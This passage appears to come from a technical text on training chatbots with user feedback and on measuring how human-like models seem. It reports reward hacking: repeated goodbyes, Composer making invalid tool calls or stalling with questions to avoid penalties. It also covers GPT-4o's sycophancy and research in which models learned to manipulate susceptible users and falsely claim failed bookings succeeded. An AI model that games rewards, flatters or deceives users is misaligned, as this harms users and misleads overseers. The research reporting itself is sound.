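| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At these rates, a million prompts would bring the first model about 1,000 hearts, the second 1,097 and the third 1,280. Han and colleagues give 95% intervals of 0.7 to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7 to 37.4% for the larger one. They calculated these intervals as if prompts were independent, but the test randomised users, and one user can leave dozens of hearts. So the real uncertainty is probably larger, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

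The reported losses of helpfulness, 4% and 16%, are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The differences in score are more informative. A gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. The second is a real loss for a model that serves everyone.

The goodbyes were reward hacking, because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In another case, the user said hello and the model replied that it had been nice chatting. Still, goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get one, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only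 about 2% to the total.

Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so they were quicker to end a conversation.

Han and colleagues considered the 0.1 weight a healthy balance. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user is leaving but not when they have just arrived.

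### Using annotators for the reward and users for the test

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project also tried to make replies more appealing to users, but it got most of its reward from annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies from the company's AI characters. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model this way and released the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. A week-long A/B test compared each release with the version already in use.

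Breadth is the average share of days on which users engaged, and depth is the average amount of activity among those who engaged. The win rates show how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's, first on conversations with the public and then on those with Meta's testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
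| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as raising both measures, but their detailed figures support six, because V8's breadth fell slightly, though by less than the margin of error. Some of the gain came from new features. V9 was the first release to let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. That would account for nearly all of V9's improvement.

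V12 had the highest win rate on public conversations and was the only release to lose depth. Nie and colleagues blamed the loss on over-optimisation and set their 65% limit on win rates, but V14 then reached 68.1% and had the biggest gain in breadth. V11 had also been over the limit. The gap between the public and internal win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12, whose internal win rate was well below 50%, and no more than 11 for any other release.

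Depth is easy to misread because it leaves out people who never engaged. Suppose 100 people send ten messages each, and a better model attracts 20 more people who send two each. Average depth falls from 10 to 8.7, although nobody uses the product less. This can't explain V12's result, since its breadth hardly changed.

The team did build models of user signals, covering hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. It decided against using any of them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for several reasons besides V12's failure:

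- **Late reactions.** Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The signal model therefore favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- **Reactions to endings.** Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, next to thanks and good wishes, which teaches the signal model to reward flattery.
- **Different habits by activity.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A model can predict reactions by recognising the activity without assessing the reply.
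- **Earlier messages.** The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up and next-message models only as extra scores to rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. These two models agreed well with the annotators' preferences in a small study. That agreement makes them safer to use, but it also means they add less to what the annotators already supplied.

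The two Meta reports use more similar methods than their labels suggest, although they appear to disagree about whether to train on user signals. Han and colleagues' form of reinforcement learning also picks the best of several replies and trains on it. The reports differ mainly in how much influence the signal has and how the company measures success. Han and colleagues gave hearts their own reward, then counted hearts again in their A/B test. Nie and colleagues gave user signals a minor role and tested each release on behaviour that the reward didn't directly measure. Training could therefore exploit the reward without automatically improving the test result, which is why V12's failure showed up.

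The products also differ in what makes a good reply. A farewell may be a good way for an assistant to end a conversation with someone who asked a question, but it is a poor reply from a character the user opened the app to talk to.

Debiasing the reward model may not be enough, because a live product also supplies the conversations that training starts from. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns. Training on real conversations can thus reinforce the style of whichever model wrote the earlier replies.

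### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

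In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

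OpenAI thought the thumbs data was probably partly to blame, but did not estimate how much it contributed. Training the same update without that reward would have shown how much it mattered, but neither post reports such a test. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combination could still have been harmful. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.2 points to the flattering reply. The honest reply still scores higher after any two changes, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.1.

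The checks before release also failed. The new model did well on automatic tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, and an A/B test that counts approval can't catch a model that has learned to win approval too easily.

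OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues had found two years earlier that preference data from annotators can also reward flattery, so dropping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have removed the risk.

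### Training on accepted code

Programmers give clearer signals, because they usually know what they are trying to write. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor trained the model on whether people accepted its suggestions. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build that November.

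A high acceptance rate requires knowing when to show nothing. Jain explains this with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the best policy is to show a suggestion only then. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would set the threshold at 40% instead. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the length of a suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

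Training uses the policy gradient theorem. With J as the average reward, it states:

gradient of J = average of (R × gradient of ln π(action | state))

Each update therefore raises the log-probability of an accepted suggestion with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of a rejected one with a weight of 0.25. The average must be over suggestions from the current policy, so after each update Cursor needs users' reactions to the new model. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the next batch of data.

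The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users got about the same amount of useful code with fewer interruptions.

Acceptance rate can still be the wrong target. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub describes how it originally trained its Copilot assistant to maximise acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% improvement on that measure.

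Cursor has moved in the same direction with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after it passes automatic tests. In the latest figures, from March 2026, A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed 2.28% more edits staying in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may itself have made users happier. The post gives no margins of error and doesn't explain whether the percentages are relative changes.

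Training on users created new opportunities for reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and the team originally threw away examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because that avoided a penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. The team noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

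Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in a live product, because people trying to finish their work complain about it. This is plausible for broken tool calls but much less convincing for flattery, which the user may enjoy.

### Learning from the next message

A follow-up message can contain far more information than a heart reaction. A user who writes "Shorter, and don't tell me to stay positive" explains what was wrong with the reply and what would have been better. Developers can use such messages in two main ways.

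The simpler method is to have a model classify the message as satisfied, dissatisfied or neither, then use the result as a reward. Composer's rate of dissatisfied follow-ups is a 2026 example of this kind of measurement. Classification is quick and needs no cooperation from the user, but it reduces the message to little more than a thumbs-down.

The other way keeps the content of the feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite an unsatisfactory reply to follow the user's next message. The rewrite became the chosen reply and the original the rejected one, giving a preference pair usable for DPO. They also inferred users' longer-term preferences from past conversations and used these to score replies. The rewriting step resembles how Wu and colleagues turned designers' comments into improved screens, and it depends just as much on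 the model following the advice correctly.

Follow-ups mislead when the user has changed their mind or learned something new. If the applicant says, "Actually, it was the Leeds one," leaving Leeds out of the earlier reply wasn't a mistake. Training on a rewrite that mentions Leeds would teach the model to guess facts it hasn't been given. A team could avoid this by keeping only the messages that correct something the model could have got right.

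User corrections also leave out people who have given up on a reply, because they don't write back. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as coding models work alone for hours, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### When manipulation earns approval

In all of these products, the model can influence the people who give the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings that included therapy-style conversations, advice and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users, for example by encouraging a harmful habit or claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

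In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The table uses an invented example to show why a small minority is enough. It gives the chance that each kind of user approves of a reply.

| Users | Honest reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible, 2% | 50% | 90% |
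| Others, 98% | 60% | 10% |

A model that is honest with everyone gets approval 59.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for one that manipulates everyone and 60.6% for one that manipulates only susceptible users. Since a policy can respond differently to different people, training will tend to produce the model that manipulates only susceptible users if the conversation reveals who they are. This would show up in an A/B test as a gain of 0.8 percentage points over the honest model.

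Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using AI judges to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

The experiments show that a reward for approval can be enough to produce targeted manipulation. They are poor evidence of how common it is in real products, because the researchers designed the users' susceptibility and the simulated users gave feedback far more readily than real ones. Users of Meta's assistant give one heart per thousand messages, and Meta also trains it on helpfulness and safety. But a developer looking only at averages would have trouble finding the problem. The developer would need to search for groups of users whom the model treats differently, then read those conversations.

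### Is engagement a fair stand-in for benefit?

The companies begin their case by criticizing annotation. Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply priorities set by researchers, while users know what they want from a conversation. People can stop using a product that does nothing for them, so continued use is at least some evidence that they value it. Nie and colleagues describe their characters as a source of entertainment, social connection and well-being, none of which can be checked against a correct answer. They also cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues, *AI companions reduce loneliness*.

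Higher engagement can also coincide with better service. Between V2 and V8 of Meta's character model, the share of replies that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But annotators had been labelling and correcting these violations, so the improvement didn't come from pursuing engagement alone. Other abilities got worse. V7 scored 50.5% on competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, though later versions recovered nearly half the loss.

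Critics object that engagement measures what people do, which can differ from what is good for them and even from what they would choose on reflection. Someone may keep talking to a chatbot because it helps, because it always agrees, or because they have come to depend on it emotionally, and the data look the same in all three cases. Williams and colleagues add that the average can improve while a few people are seriously harmed. Short tests can also miss harm. Meta's A/B tests lasted a week and its retention measure covered two weeks, but a habit that damages someone's work or friendships may take months to show.

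Different measures of engagement also favour different replies. Rewarding hearts produced goodbyes and fewer questions, while rewarding another message within ten minutes would favour replies that keep the conversation going. For the rejected applicant, rewarding hearts might produce "You've got this! Sending love!" and rewarding another message might produce "Want to guess what went wrong?" The most useful result could be a single conversation that leads to a better CV, with no further visit for months, but a retention measure would count the applicant as a lost user.

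The stand-in is most reasonable where users can check the result and have a reason to reject a bad one. For example, code that stays in a project has usually survived some use. The stand-in is weakest in emotional support and advice, where users can easily mistake a pleasant reply for a good one. These are also among the uses where Meta gained the most hearts.

Developers can reduce the risk by using engagement as one of several tests instead of maximising it. They could ask a random sample of users a few weeks later whether the advice had helped, and compare the answers between versions of the model. These answers would be fewer than hearts and arrive later, so they would be more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for training it daily. Developers could also look separately at the heaviest users, whose activity contributes most to depth.

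## Measuring human-likeness, and what ordinary post-training does to it

A team that wants a chatbot to write more like a person can check its progress in three ways, which can give conflicting results. It can ask people whether the text seems human, compare the text statistically with human writing, or test how well the model predicts what people do.

| Measure | Typical test | What it can miss |
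|---|---|---|
| People's verdict | A judge reads messages from a person and a model and picks the person | Judges may be wrong about how people write |
| Statistical resemblance | A program compares many texts on grammar, vocabulary and variety | Whether any single text makes sense |
| Prediction of behaviour | The model gives a probability to what each person did next | How the model's own text reads |

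Suppose a chatbot answers every rejected applicant with "oh no, so sorry, that's rubbish". Most people who saw one of these messages would believe a friend had typed it. But a thousand friends would send hundreds of different messages, so a statistical comparison would quickly expose the chatbot. The chatbot would also predict friends' messages very badly, because it gives every other message almost no probability.

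### People's verdict in Turing tests

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. Turing also predicted that by about 2000, judges would be right 70% of the time after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was never his criterion for passing.

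*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and a model side by side. Some models had a minimal prompt, with the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also had a persona prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the model as the human.

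| Model | Prompt | Undergraduate judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Minimal | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 18% | 27% |

A perfect imitation of the human participants would have won 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% overall, so its messages must have differed from theirs in ways that judges took as signs of a person. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well someone fits the judge's idea of a human. They add that the human participants might have done just as well if they had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

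Longer conversations didn't help the judges much. In 396 games of 15 minutes each, they picked GPT-5 with the persona prompt as the human 59% of the time, Llama with the same prompt 56%, and ELIZA 17%.

Judges in the shorter games paid more attention to personality than to intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges most often based their verdicts on linguistic style, such as a typo. Verdicts were more accurate when the judge noticed that someone didn't know a fact any AI model would know.

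A more recent test used Finnish, which has less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, therefore expected judges to spot the model more easily. In May 2026, 36 people put questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers had the model write its own prompt from a description of the experiment, instead of writing a persona for it, and added only an instruction to match the length of the other person's answers.

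The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model passed by the researchers' criterion because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But with so few games, the 95% interval for the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. The result is therefore also consistent with judges who tend to be right twice as often as they are wrong.

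When judges gave language as their reason, they were wrong much more often than right, mainly because they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves, then judged the reply with a missing comma and a word like "gonna" to be human. A developer training a model to win this game would therefore make it use slang and drop commas, whether or not Finns write that way to strangers. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked better.

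### Grammar, vocabulary and stock phrases

People write differently, so a statistical comparison has to allow for normal variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures the average gap between model and human text on established scales of style, then divides it by the usual variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. A gap of 6 points becomes 3 if human passages usually vary by 2 points, but 0.5 if they vary by 12. Model text that is more uniform than human text also counts as a poor imitation, even if its average is right.

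The best-known study of this kind is *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025), published in PNAS. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises its method and results. The researchers had six models each continue 500-word passages by people for another 500 words, then counted 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric.

Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests, used present participial clauses such as "leaving you exhausted" two to five times as often as people did. They also used nominalisations, which are nouns like "rejection" made from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. Using the 66 features, a classifier correctly identified the source of a text, either a person or one of the six models, 66% of the time.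 Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found similar differences. Essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even minimal edits by a model cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and raised adjectives by 40 to 87%, while people revising essays typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. A model asked to tidy up a personal message could therefore make it sound noticeably less personal.

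*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more than models do. In its larger collection of texts, "one of the most" appears 2,787 times in the model texts and 870 times in the human texts. Participial clauses and phrases like this are ordinary English, so they stand out only across many texts, and a judge reading a single message is unlikely to notice them.

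Asking a model to write like a particular author doesn't remove the model's own habits. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated review writers, and each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster on a map of writing styles. Some models covered a wider range of styles than others.

### Repetition within and between models

A model can also be repetitive in what it says. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. A program converted each answer to a list of numbers and measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

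Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. For reference, Jiang and colleagues showed that answers to different requests have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request will share a subject and vocabulary even if their ideas differ, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Of these pairs, 20 to 32% also scored above 0.8. The original pairs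 passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Time was one of the least varied topics. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with many rarer images. Much of this variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

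Neither study gave people the same metaphor-writing task. If 80% of people also compared time to a river, the models' answers would be dull but human-like. Both studies also mainly compare companies' finished models, so the repetition could come from similar training text, post-training or both.

### Predicting what people do: Psych-201

Comparing models before and after post-training gives better evidence of what post-training changes. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using Psych-201, a collection of behavioural experiments written out as text. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people and covers tasks such as choosing between gambles, playing economic games and making moral judgements.

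Each transcript records one person's whole session. In one experiment, people saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed E if the word existed in English or R if it didn't. The model reads everything up to a response and gives a probability p to the response the person made. Its loss is −ln p, so lower is better. The best model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, had an average loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of about 21%. This is better than it may seem because some responses are freely chosen words, which are harder to predict than a choice between two keys.

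Binz and colleagues tested three families of open models (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) on people whose data they had set aside. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average gap in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to read images.

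Post-training made predictions worse almost everywhere, but only slightly. If the losses of two models were normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model was higher than one from the base model 54% of the time.

The gap was wider in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the newer instruction-tuned models could predict people as well as older ones did while falling further behind their own base models.

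Psych-201 measures behaviour, so a model that predicts someone's choice between two gambles may still write stiff messages. Binz and colleagues cite Reinhart and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models write less human-like text than their base models. They also cite work in which base models better predicted how long people take to read each word.

The comparison can't show that RLHF is the cause, because post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, and often with other methods. Binz and colleagues suggest that RLHF contributes because it is designed to maximise user engagement. Only some versions of RLHF are designed for engagement, since annotators usually reward helpfulness instead.

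### Typical text, sharper probabilities and the assistant role

The loss of variety may start with the annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to typicality bias, their preference for familiar wording. Suppose the reference model gives three equally good replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If annotators judged only quality, the replies would earn equal rewards, and the best policy under a KL penalty would leave the probabilities unchanged.

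Now suppose that familiarity adds α ln π_ref(y) to the reward of each reply y. The formula for the best policy then makes the new probabilities proportional to:

π_ref(y) × e^((α/β) ln π_ref(y)) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. The probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the model usually gives the most typical reply even though the other two are just as good. The bias causes this sharpening, and a small β makes it stronger. The KL penalty alone doesn't cause it.

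Sharpening can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were asked to pick evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one, and it traces the problem to post-training. For some requests, the difference in log-probability between options was above 14, which makes one option more than a million times as likely as another. Developers often try to increase variety by raising the temperature, which divides such differences before the model picks a word. At a temperature of 2, a difference of 14 would still leave a ratio of about 1,100 to 1.

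If sharpening were the whole explanation, though, the most likely answer would stay the same, because raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order. Binz and colleagues considered whether post-trained models simply give less varied responses than people, a concern they link to a 2023 study of RLHF and diversity by Kirk and colleagues, and they checked whether the most likely answer changed. The invented example below illustrates the check with a trick question that 70% of people fall for.

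| Model | Probability of the wrong answer | Average loss | How often its top answer matches a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people exactly | 0.70 | 0.61 | 70% |
| Same top answer, but sharper | 0.95 | 0.93 | 70% |
| Trained to answer correctly | 0.10 | 1.64 | 30% |

Sharpening raises the loss but leaves the last column unchanged. In the experiments with a fixed set of choices, the post-trained models' top answers matched people's less often than the base models' did. Post-training must therefore have changed which answers the models rated most likely. This result covers only choices in experiments, so typicality bias could still explain much of the loss of variety in prose.

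An assistant's job also calls for behaviour unlike people's, such as getting trick questions right where people often rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest on reasoning tasks and tasks about language, which fits this explanation. Base models learn only to predict human text, so they should do particularly well on the language tasks.

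Another result suggests that the assistant role itself makes models worse at predicting people. A chat template marks which parts of a conversation belong to the user and which to the assistant. Instruction-tuned models predicted people less well with their usual template than without it, especially in the Qwen3 family. The template doesn't change the model's parameters, so the worse predictions come from how the conversation is presented. But the template can't explain the main result, because Binz and colleagues left it out of those tests.

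Preference training may also do little to preserve a model's unusual replies. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well where tastes differed, even when the answers were similar in overall quality. Errors like these can narrow the range of a model's replies, as in the earlier example of naming a colour of the rainbow.

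### Asking for more variety, or training for it

Verbalized Sampling tries to recover variety without training. The prompt asks for several replies and the probability of each, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This relies on the fact that a model can often describe a range of answers that it can't produce by answering repeatedly.

The probabilities may not be why this method helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking only for all the answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers without probabilities and 87.2% with them. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% without them and 93.8% with them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had also found that asking for several answers at once worked.

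Changing how the model picks words seems less effective. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely words according to how confident the model is, but 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They argue that training should also help, so that users don't have to find the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result shows only that min-p didn't work. In their tests, better prompts reliably increased variety. The rarer metaphors appeared even without special prompting, so the models hadn't lost them.

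The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), MoDA, adds special tokens to the prompt and trains the model to give a different kind of answer for each. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary its answers on demand, and reports that this kept the model's attempts at mathematics and code varied during reinforcement learning. Variety matters there because nearly identical attempts earn nearly identical rewards, which give the model little to learn from.

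More variety doesn't necessarily make text more human-like. A model that compared time to a teaspoon in half of its answers would score well on variety but badly on resemblance to human writing. To find out how often a model should compare time to a river, a team would have to collect metaphors for time from people and compare them with the model's.

Describing a person to a model can evidently make it sound like a person without making it better at predicting a particular person's responses. The slangy persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test from 36% to 73%. Binz and colleagues gave models real details about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, and found almost no effect on how well the models predicted that participant's responses (the change in d ranged from −0.02 to 0.02).

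Training on human behaviour worked better. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller collection that Psych-201 extends. Binz and colleagues tested it on new tasks and found that it predicted people better, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.48, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is probably larger than the typical loss from ordinary post-training. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like if its examples show what people do. Centaur's examples were choices and answers from psychology experiments, which include very little text like the messages friends write to each other.

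## Tuning a model to write more like a person

No model can write like people in general, because a text to a friend and a hotel manager's apology have little style in common. A team has to choose a register, the style people use in one kind of situation, before it collects any data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the register and a measure. For replies to the rejected job applicant, the register might be texts between friends. The measure might be how often readers pick the model's text over a real friend's, with 50% as the target.
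2. Collect real examples, with the writers' consent, and note anything the writer knew that the conversation doesn't mention.
3. Build preference pairs in which both replies say the same thing in different styles.
4. Train, usually with SFT on the chosen replies and then with DPO or a reward.
5. Test style and ability separately. New readers judge replies to new kinds of message, and the old and new models take the same tests of accuracy and instruction-following.

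The pairs need care because DPO can learn from any difference between the two replies. These examples are invented.

| Chosen | Rejected | What training can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "ugh, happened to me last year, it's the worst" | "I'm an AI, so I have no experience of this." | A casual tone, and claiming a past |
| "ugh, that's the worst. want me to look at your cv?" | "I am sorry to hear this. Would you like me to review your CV?" | A casual tone |

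### Casual answers from a prompt

In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025, AAAI-26 workshop), Çalık and Akkus tuned three open chat models without collecting any human writing. They used Llama 3 405B to write questions and Llama 3 70B to answer each one twice. They prompted the 70B model once to chat as if with a friend, share stories and not bother mentioning that it was an AI, and once to answer formally without personal opinions. The casual answer served as the chosen reply and the formal one as the rejected reply, which gave 10,884 pairs on 256 topics. They then trained each model using DPO with β = 0.1, which took two to four hours on two GPUs.

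To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the model instead of the model itself. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, which Çalık and Akkus used, B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only B and A, so a team can remove the correction and get the original model back.

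Çalık and Akkus chose a low rank to protect the models' general knowledge. However, the rank limits only how many independent directions the correction can have, and the numbers in B and A can still grow large enough to change the models' behaviour a lot. Çalık and Akkus report no other rank for comparison, so their results don't show how much protection rank 8 gave.

| Model | Voters picked the tuned version | Instruction-following before | Change | Average change on five other tests |
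|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 89.6% | 74.1 | −9.1 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 89.5% | 75.9 | −3.0 | +0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 79.6% | 63.8 | −9.3 | +1.07 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Çalık and Akkus conclude that tuning caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and the average over all six tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. But the Llama model's failure rate on IFEval rose from about 26% to 35%. Since the test has about 500 prompts, falls of nine points are probably not due to chance, though Qwen's smaller fall could be. The training pairs may well be the cause, because they reward a chatty answer whether or not it follows instructions.

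### What the voters compared

A prompt determined which answer counted as human-like, and people gave their judgement only in the final vote. The training therefore taught the model to write as if it had been given a casual prompt. The study lacks an obvious comparison with the original model given the same prompt. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any training. If a prompt worked as well as tuning here, the only benefit of tuning would be not having to send the prompt with each message, and a team could avoid the loss in instruction-following by not tuning the model.

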